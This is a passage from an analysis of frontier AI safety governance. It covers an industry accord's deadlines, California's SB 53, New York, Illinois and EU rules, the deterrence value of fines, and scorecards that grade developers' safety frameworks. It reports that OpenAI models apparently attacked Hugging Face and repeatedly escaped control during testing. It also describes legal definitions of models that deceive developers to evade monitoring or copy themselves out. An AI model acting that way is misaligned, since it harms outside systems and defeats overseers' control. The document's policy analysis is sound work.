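| December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls |
| January 2027 | Aim for a compliance review by an independent committee of the board |

None of these dates is a deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, agree a scope in the spring and still have no findings a year later without missing any of them. The board committee could hold its first review in January, before the auditor had found anything, and the companies promised only to "aim" for that review.

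The order of the deadlines is also a little awkward, because each company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. This could help if the auditor helps expose weak standards before they take effect, but it would be a problem if the auditor helped write them, because the auditor would later be checking its own work.

The auditor's job also needs to be defined more clearly. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said in December that the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Assessing controls could mean a single visit, while monitoring suggests continuous work with access to live systems. A company signing a contract this month should specify which service it is buying, what the auditor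 may see, when the first findings are due and how much the public will learn. Without these terms, the minimalist package would probably satisfy the accord.

Still, the accord has already led companies that had never promised an outside audit to say publicly that they will hire an auditor by a set date, and in January anyone can ask them who the auditor is.

### Proposals for a standards body

If each company writes its own minimum standards, six auditors could approve six very different sets of controls. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards and best practices, and Mascellino notes that they accepted that the accord's measures might later become law. These meetings fall short of a standards body with its own staff and the power to reject a company's work.

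Anthropic describes a stronger role for outsiders in its policy. In the short run, it suggests, independent bodies such as standards organisations and auditors might review developers' arguments that their models are safe and enforce high standards through voluntary arrangements. In the longer run, it would prefer outside parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. If national regulators take on this role, Anthropic wants countries to align their standards of evidence so that developers don't move to the most lenient country. Brundage and colleagues think the auditors themselves need credible oversight.

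A body of this kind would have two jobs, writing the standard and checking the auditors. Developers know the technology best, so they have to help write the standard, but they would also be bound by it and would be tempted to make it lenient. In the United States, exactly two of the five members of the board that inspects audit firms must be or have been certified public accountants, and fees from listed companies and brokers fund the board. An AI body could likewise limit developers' influence by giving them a minority of seats and collecting a fixed fee from each. It could use part of the money to assign and pay auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment.

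A voluntary body could start quickly and revise its standards as the science improved. But a developer could leave as soon as it received a bad result, and the standards would not bind developers that never joined, including most of the Chinese ones. Developers would need a reason to join and stay, perhaps because insurers or large customers required membership, or else membership would have to be compulsory. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of a federal bill from June, includes provisions on independent verification and on the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Unlike an audit duty in state law, the draft is not yet binding.

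## Enforcement by law

A company that breaks a purely voluntary policy has usually broken no law. Legislators can change this without writing the policy themselves by requiring a developer to publish a framework for managing severe risks, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether it does. These duties depend on each other, because a company could ignore a strict framework if it only had to publish one, or avoid having a framework if it only had to follow the one it had. The ban on misleading statements matters because most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from the company.

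California was the first US state to pass a law enforcing frontier AI developers' written risk policies. The law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. It holds each company to its own policy, so a company can limit its obligations under the law by promising little.

### California's SB 53

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, quotes the law's main clauses. The law covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started training, a model using about 10²⁶ computational operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework, but all frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The clause that sets fines applies only to large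 developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without risking those fines.

A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards
- setting and assessing thresholds for catastrophic capabilities
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
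- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out the framework
- managing catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including models that evade oversight

The law doesn't set any threshold or minimum safeguard. For example, a company could probably satisfy the requirement on third parties by writing that it consults outside experts where it considers this useful.

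A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack conducted without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

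The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The public may therefore learn of a change after it takes effect. The law also doesn't prevent a developer from weakening its commitments.

Developers report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

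- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke such deception don't count)

Large developers must also send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

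Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. A large developer can face the penalty if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited misleading statement or doesn't follow its own framework. A developer accused of making a misleading statement has a defence if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The defence doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so an honest mistake about what the framework required could still be a violation.

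### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) follow California's model. The EU's AI Act instead places duties directly on developers, and its Code of Practice describes one way to meet them.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
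| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for most provisions, January 2028 for audits | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines |
| What the developer must follow | Its own framework | Its own framework, in more detail than in California | Its own framework | The Act, usually by way of the Code |
| Independent checks | Describe how it uses third parties | No audit required | An audit every year | Outside evaluation of most new models |
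| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations, with a separate limit for first ones | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The legislature originally approved fines ten times as high as those in the final law, but the governor negotiated them down.

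The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the framework requirement is in the later group of provisions to take effect, along with the audits. On that reading, developers would have no Illinois framework to follow in 2027, though their California frameworks would cover much of the same ground.

The main addition in the Illinois law is the audit duty. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor will still assess the company mainly against its own framework. The law sets detailed requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. The Daily Herald reported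 before the signing that lawmakers had postponed the start by a year and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

The EU leaves developers less freedom over what their policies contain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the Code. For instance, signatories must protect their models at least against non-state thieves and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems. They must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the new model is as safe as one they have already assessed. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show another way that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office may send it more requests for information.

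The EU's deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report, due within 60 days of resolution, must explain the root cause.

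### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

Congress can override these state laws, and the Trump administration has wanted it to. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers for a federal bill that would override many of them. An executive order can't cancel a state law, though, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

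In July 2026, when Congress had proposals but no enacted framework, OpenAI's policy chief supported "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that gradually become a national standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He included independent audits among the essential elements. He warned that a patchwork of laws would take resources away from safety, and he thought states should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

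There is a good case for one national standard, because three sets of state deadlines and definitions create legal work without making models safer. But Congress could remove the state duties without creating equivalent ones, which would make developers' frameworks voluntary again in the United States. The White House accord is also voluntary, so it would not replace those duties.

### Why companies keep two documents

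Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary policy, which could go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI separated its policies in a similar way in May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework alongside the Preparedness Framework.

A company can have sensible reasons for keeping both a compliance framework and a voluntary policy. A law may require it to cover subjects that its own policy doesn't. For example, Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, for which its voluntary policy currently has no thresholds. A voluntary policy can also include ambitious goals, whereas Anthropic would probably choose easier goals for its safety roadmap if missing one could cost it $1 million.

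But the arrangement also gives a company a reason to make its firmest promises in the voluntary document. Suppose a developer promises in its voluntary policy not to release a model until its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, but writes in its compliance framework only that it "evaluates the effectiveness of safeguards before release". It then tests a filter, finds that it stops 90%, and releases the model anyway. This breaks the voluntary policy, but the attorney general can't fine the developer for failing to follow its framework, because it did evaluate the filter before release.

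The ban on misleading statements limits this advantage. It applies to the compliance framework and also to what a developer says about its management of catastrophic risk. If the company announced that the filter had met the 95% standard, knowing it had not, the attorney general could act. A case would be much harder to make if the company admitted the result or said nothing.

A legislature could close the gap by treating every published commitment on catastrophic risk as part of the legal framework. Some companies would respond by publishing fewer commitments, so the public would lose information. More modestly, developers could publish a table listing each promise in the voluntary policy and the matching clause, if any, in the compliance framework. Customers and investors could then see which promises are legally enforceable.

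The EU's method is less open to this problem, because a company can't avoid the Act's duties by leaving them out of its own document. But it requires officials to decide in advance what good practice looks like. If they are wrong, or the science changes, developers may have to spend money on measures that don't help. SB 53 lets each company adapt quickly, which is valuable in a field where Anthropic has revised its policy four times since February.

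### What the fines amount to

Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the violation is worth to it. Suppose a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion skips a test that its framework requires so that it can release a model a month early, which would bring in an extra $100 million in profit. The table treats this as one violation and assumes the maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time the company needs to take in that much revenue | Fine as a share of the gain |
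|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of RAISE | $1 million | 26 minutes | 1% |
| A repeat violation of SB 315 or RAISE | $3 million | 79 minutes | 3% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 11 days | 600% |

If the company has a one in four chance of being caught, its expected fine under SB 53 is $250,000 per violation, and the attorney general would have to prove 400 separate violations to cancel out the gain. Under the AI Act, the expected fine is $150 million, more than the company would gain by skipping the test. The EU fine would stop deterring this company only if the chance of paying it fell below one in six.

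The state figures depend heavily on how a court counts violations. The penalty clause in SB 53 doesn't specify whether releasing a model without a required test is one violation, one for each day the model stays online, or one for each missing safeguard. Even a daily count would cap the penalty for a month at about $30 million.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have allowed much larger fines, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the first fine could have reached $100 million, enough to cancel the gain in the example. The bill would also have required annual audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

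California's law enforces a company's own promises, so if the state raised the cap on fines, lawyers would advise the company to promise less. A large fine works better when the law sets a minimum that the company can't avoid by changing its framework, as the EU does. If California raised its penalty, it would do well to set minimum content for the framework at the same time.

In a lawsuit, the company may have to pay a fine and hand over internal records, and it may lose customers if the records look bad. The costs beyond the fine are hard to estimate, but for a company of this size they would probably exceed $1 million.

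### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued that the High rating required safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework against misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sabotage of safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

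OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's system card.

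The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model already led public tests of autonomous work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive measure of this ability and used substitutes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the relevant documents and didn't find their wording ambiguous.

The dispute depends first on what the framework meant and only then on what the model could do. OpenAI's reading may be the one the framework's drafters intended, but the company published its clarification alongside the model it affected, when the narrower reading was already useful to the company. Under SB 53, OpenAI could easily have avoided the argument by amending the sentence before the release and publishing its reasons.

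The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it had not announced a case over the release by early December, so the allegation remains unresolved. The allegation concerned a text that OpenAI no longer presents as its main legal document, because the company published a separate compliance framework three months later. Nothing shows that the dispute caused the change, but anyone making a similar complaint today would first have to find the disputed safeguard in the newer document.

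### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 was a poor fit for the most serious incident of its first year, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. This was possible under the law's definitions because nobody was reported hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category of reportable incident requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, which leaves much room for judgement.

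The EU Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches looks closer to what happened, though it is debatable whether it covers a model still in testing.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but the attack changed its position. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company now wanted the state to toughen the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November he sued under the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, which are conditions that endanger the public. These laws are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on its thresholds.

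The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

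Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. It pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

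Having to give up profits would change the arithmetic above, because a company that must return everything it gains from a violation has no reason to commit one unless it expects to escape notice. The unfair competition law also allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total can exceed SB 53's $1 million. In a case over pelvic mesh implants, a California court penalized Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations, and an appeals court upheld about $302 million of the penalty.

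The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. Before fining a company, it must send its preliminary findings and consider the company's reply. Developers are therefore likely to receive requests for documents, or for access to a model, well before any fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn, which could cost a company more than the fine.

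### Misleading consumers and investors

California's case shows that a company can face liability for its safety promises whichever document contains them. If a company falsely states in public that a model is under constant monitoring, and customers rely on that statement, consumer protection law may apply even if the statement appears only in a voluntary policy or a blog post. This weakens the advantage of keeping two documents and may also encourage companies to say less about safety in any document.

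In November, four advocacy groups also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law. They argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. As evidence, they cite the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

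Anthropic had good reason to include that warning. Under US securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement was materially false or left out something important, generally without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Suppose a developer raised $10 billion while wrongly stating that its models were below a dangerous threshold, and the shares fell 10% when the truth came out. Investors could claim up to about $1 billion, which is 1,000 times the maximum fine under SB 53. A developer's lawyers may therefore check a sentence about risk more carefully in a share prospectus than in a safety framework.

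### What regulators need to check a claim

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. So far, events have largely supported the objection. A watchdog group made the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex after reading public documents, and no one else could learn of the attack on Hugging Face until the company told OpenAI about it.

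In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) defends the basic design of SB 53. The report argues that regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 addresses this by trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and by giving public bodies a part in verifying it. Ziosi presents the law as a first step and says California will need stronger capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates its own development.

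The table applies those needs to claims a developer might make. The suggestions in the last column go further than the Carnegie report's summary.

| Claim | What California receives under SB 53 | What would let it check |
|---|---|---|
| "Our model is below the threshold" | A published summary of the assessment | The full test results, and a qualified outsider who can repeat the tests |
| "Our model weights are secure" | A description of the company's practices | An independent security test and the access logs |
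| "We have had no reportable incidents" | Nothing, if the company files no report | A log of lesser incidents, with the reason for not reporting each one |
| "Models we use internally pose little risk" | A summary, normally every three months | The underlying assessment, and a record of what the models can access |

The incident log would probably add the most. If the state had received one, it could have asked about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments without waiting for an outside victim. But a log of every unusual event would soon overwhelm a small office, and the Carnegie report identifies sorting incident information as one of California's main design choices. The state could ask for immediate notice whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, and for a quarterly list of everything else.

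The EU has broader powers for this work. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas, but the dispute with OpenAI suggests that a company can answer slowly and narrowly, and getting the rest may take a court order. Illinois will at least have an auditor's report each year from 2028, and it plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law.

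## Scoring the text of a policy

US state laws mostly hold a developer to its own written policy, so a regulator can enforce little if that policy is weak. Anyone can judge the text without access to the company. A grader picks one dated version, checks it against a list of what a good policy would contain, and records the sentence that justifies each mark.

In September 2024, Jonas Schuett and two colleagues at GovAI proposed an early rubric for scoring these policies, with seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators. Two criteria concern whether the policy would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, three whether the company is likely to follow it, and two whether outsiders could judge both. Graders would give grades from A to F through a survey, an audit or a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, read each other's reasons and grade again. The rubric relies heavily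 on expert judgement because experts often disagree about whether a given safeguard would keep risk acceptable.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risk management, asks many small questions instead of the few large ones. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes SaferAI's scale, which runs from 0% for a practice the policy doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary one. In its most detailed study, SaferAI applied 65 criteria to the twelve policies that METR compared. It adapted the criteria from risk management in older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions.

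| Dimension | What the criteria cover | Median | Highest score | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, the search for unknown ones, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, thresholds for capabilities and safeguards, and when to halt | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, protection against misuse and misalignment, and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
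| Risk governance | Who decides, advises, audits and oversees | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Graders can award 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A bare mention earns 10%, and a detailed commitment with minor gaps earns 75%. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then checked all the marks for consistency. SaferAI published over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so a company that disputes a mark can see which sentence it was based on.

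Cohere had the lowest total score, at 8%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less. All twelve scored zero on three criteria because none of them states the risk it will accept as a number that combines severity with probability, justifies accepting more risk than other industries do, or promises to let outside evaluators report without interference. Nine scored zero on searching for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

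A company that copied the best-scoring wording on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median. The easiest gains are in governance, where companies could adopt the risk officers, board committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines already have. The combined score for risk analysis is only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do it well.

Some of the best wording may also have been easy to adopt, because a company with less capable models may never have to act on its strictest promises. Companies outside the five leading developers hold the top mark on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its commitment to annual external audits and came third overall with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy, but readers have reason to want someone else to mark the same text before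 they trust the result.

### Working out one score

OpenAI's policy is a good worked example because its April 2025 text is still in force. The table shows SaferAI's marks for governance. Each group's contribution is the simple average of the marks for its criteria, multiplied by the group's weight.

| Group and weight | Marks for each criterion (%) | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making, 25% | Named risk owners 10, management risk committee 0, rules for release decisions 75, response to incidents 25 | 27.5 | 6.9 |
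| Advice and challenge, 20% | Executive risk officer 0, advisory committee 90, risk tracking 75, people who can challenge management 50, reports to leaders 75, central risk team 0 | 48.3 | 9.7 |
| Audit, 20% | Internal 0, external 50 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Oversight, 20% | Board committee 90, another body outside the board 0 | 45 | 9.0 |
| Culture, 10% | Tone set by leaders 25, risk culture 10, speaking up 25 | 20 | 2.0 |
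| Transparency, 5% | Publishes its risks 75, publishes its governance structure 75, shares information with peers and governments 10 | 53.3 | 2.7 |
| Governance score | | | 35 |

OpenAI scored 32% for identification, 28% for analysis, 38% for treatment and 35% for the remaining dimension. The four scores average 33.25%, which rounds to its published total of 33%.

The advisory committee scores 90% because OpenAI describes in some detail what its Safety Advisory Group reviews and recommends. The same group scores only 50% under "people who can challenge management" because OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. Two of the low marks result from scoring only the framework. OpenAI said in August that a research leader covers each of its three tracked subjects, and its separate whistleblowing policy bans retaliation, but these facts would not count because they are not in the framework.

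Another grader could reasonably disagree with some of these marks. For example, OpenAI sets no deadline for telling its board committee about a decision, so 75% might be fairer than 90% for that criterion. The change would lower OpenAI's total by less than 0.4 percentage points, because the criterion carries 2.5% of the total weight (25% × 20% × 50%).

The weights are easier to criticise. A perfect commitment to halt development until safeguards are ready is worth 3.25 points out of 100. Strong language about the company's commitment to managing risk is worth 0.83 points, more than four times as much as a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings (0.19 points), although it is far easier to write. A company that uses the criteria to improve its own policy should decide on its own weights first.

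### What has changed since

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, xAI's text of August 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. Anthropic and Google have since replaced theirs, and the Future of Life Institute credits Meta with a more detailed framework too. The institute also says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after the study described here, so any quoted score needs its date and the policy version it covers.

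Anthropic's February rewrite is the most disputed change that any developer has made to its policy, yet it would hardly affect the company's total score. SaferAI had given version 2.2 half marks for its commitment to pause, which contributed about 1.6 points to a total of 34.25%. If the rewritten policy got no marks for this, the total would fall to about 32.6%, just below OpenAI's. Full marks for external audit, given for the new outside reviews of Risk Reports, would add 0.6 points and bring the two companies level again. The marks for the few commitments a reader cares most about are therefore a better place to start than the total.

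### The Future of Life Institute's panel

The Future of Life Institute scores companies by expert judgement instead of fixed weights. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reviewed the evidence. Each graded only the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps individual grades confidential.

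For safety frameworks, the panel gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. DeepSeek and Mistral, which have no framework, failed. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also have none but got a D-, partly because reviewers credited them for having safety teams, so these grades don't depend on the text alone.

The institute found that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Reviewers objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its advisory group, that Google DeepMind doesn't make clear who decides, and that Meta gives its board no power over deployment. One reviewer called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody has defined authority to act on them. Among other changes, the institute wants Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer and OpenAI to end its leaders' power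 to override the advisory group.

The rise in Anthropic's grade is harder to explain. The Future of Life Institute gave its framework a C+ in December 2025 and a higher grade in a later edition, after Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause. One reviewer said that dropping the pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers praised the new policy's detail and its provisions for outside review, which may have outweighed the loss of the pause. The panel also gained a member between the two editions. Because the individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers became more impressed or the new member was more generous.

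Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's average across all six areas fell from 2.31 in December to 2.28 in the summer. The results table shows this as a drop from C+ to C, while the report's text still gives OpenAI a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions customers that the index does not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

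### Where graders disagree

A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), covers companies' wider conduct, including their safety research and their preparation for security threats. The first three columns of results in the table concern safety frameworks, and the last covers everything AI Lab Watch scores.

| Company | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
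|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | 27% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | 5% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | 3% |

All three put Anthropic first or joint first. The agreement between SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent assessments would be, because the institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and drew on evidence SaferAI supplied.

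The raters disagree most about Google DeepMind and Meta. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 56% for supporting safety research and Meta 28%, but SaferAI ignores such work unless a company commits to it in its policy. SaferAI slightly favours Meta because Meta describes specific scenarios that could lead to catastrophe, while Google DeepMind often writes that it "may" do something. The institute's panel read much the same evidence but preferred Google DeepMind, though its lead over Meta shrank in the summer.

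Small gaps between companies' scores depend on how SaferAI weights the four dimensions. If it moved five percentage points of weight from governance to risk analysis, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at about 33%. Large gaps are much more reliable. Cohere scored at most 12% in each dimension and Anthropic at least 21%, so no set of weights could put Cohere ahead. Scores can also change slightly without a new policy. SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% in July 2025 and 34% in the later study, but Anthropic's published changelog lists no new version in between.

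SaferAI's individual marks are also open to challenge. OpenAI's halt clause is a firm promise, while xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". SaferAI gave both 50% for their policy on halting, although its rule is to score optional wording lower. It also gave xAI zero for numerical safeguard thresholds, despite xAI's numerical limit on answers to restricted queries. SaferAI may have counted that figure under risk thresholds, where xAI got 10%.

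Keeping track of policy versions is another problem. SaferAI's company summaries include praise for Google DeepMind for naming three councils that take part in risk decisions, but elsewhere in the study SaferAI marks the company down for removing those names. The four reviewers discussed their marks until few disagreements remained, so the published scores don't show how much the reviewers disagreed at first. A more informative study would have two people mark each policy separately and publish both sets of marks before discussing them.

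### Standards from older industries

SaferAI wants companies to state in numbers how much risk they accept, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. AI developers lack the failure records that older industries have, so they could not show that they were meeting such a limit. One could therefore argue that SaferAI marks companies down for admitting what they don't know.

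SaferAI replies that its criteria are deliberately aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A better reply is that a company needs failure statistics only to check whether it is within its risk limit, not to decide what the limit should be. Stating the limit would let the public object to it and let staff know what their safeguards are meant to achieve. A precise number may make the company's knowledge seem more precise than it is, so the company should publish its uncertainty alongside the number.

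The objection also affects only part of the score. The criteria on how much risk is acceptable make up 8.75% of the total, and a company can earn some of those marks with a description in words. Meta got 75% on one of these criteria for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent. Governance counts for 25%, and a company can appoint an internal auditor without accident data.

Policies that use quantitative benchmarks can also score poorly. METR found that xAI and Magic rely on such benchmarks more than most developers, yet their total scores are 16% and 11%. A benchmark gives a company an exact trigger, but it earns few marks if the policy doesn't say what happens once the trigger is reached or who decides.

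### How scoring affects what companies write

A longer policy has more chances to match an item on the checklist. Amazon got the highest mark for security measures, 74%, with nearly three pages of details such as the encryption standards it uses. Those details are useful to an auditor, but they don't prove that the measures would stop a determined thief. SaferAI mostly checks whether a policy describes a process and can't tell whether the process is good. A company could set its capability thresholds far too high and still score well for having them.

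SaferAI limits this bias by leaving out research papers and system cards, which large companies publish more of. It also rewards firm wording, which is often shorter than hedged wording. Comparing each policy's score with its word count would be a simple test for the bias. If the two rose together, graders could ask for the shortest passage that satisfies each criterion and ignore the rest.

Public scores give companies no reason to write less, because a company loses marks for leaving commitments out. Some still worry that scores will have this effect, since critics can only attack promises that exist. In 2025 xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments, and Google DeepMind replaced one threshold, which gave a twofold acceleration of AI research as an example, with a vaguer one. SaferAI lowered both companies' marks. The scores didn't prevent these changes, but avoiding legal liability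 for broken promises is a more plausible motive for them.

Karnofsky complains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that rigid commitments had distorted Anthropic's safety work, and a grader who rewards firm promises might push other companies into the same mistake. SaferAI partly allows for this by letting companies earn marks on some criteria through independent checks instead of firm public commitments. It also accepts that flexible wording can suit a policy meant mainly to help a company learn. But such wording is a serious weakness in a policy that regulators and the public are supposed to enforce, so a grader should decide which purpose the policy serves before marking it.

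Scoring could also tempt a company to add promises it doesn't expect to keep. SaferAI acknowledges this risk but takes each promise at face value, so a careful company with a short policy can score below a careless one with a detailed policy.

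## Comparing the written policy with what the company does

Graders who take every promise at face value can't tell which companies keep their promises. To find out, someone has to look for evidence that the company carried out each promise, and for many promises public records are enough.

### How to mark a promise

The checker first finds the version of the policy that applied when the company acted, because a later version may have dropped the promise. From that text they copy every promise that has a deadline or describes something an outsider could observe, leaving out anything the company only "expects" to do. The checker then looks for a public record, such as a system card, a changelog or an answer to a journalist, and gives each promise one of four marks:

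- Kept: the company did what it promised, on time.
- Late: it did so after the deadline.
- Broken: it did something else, or the deadline has passed and it still hasn't acted.
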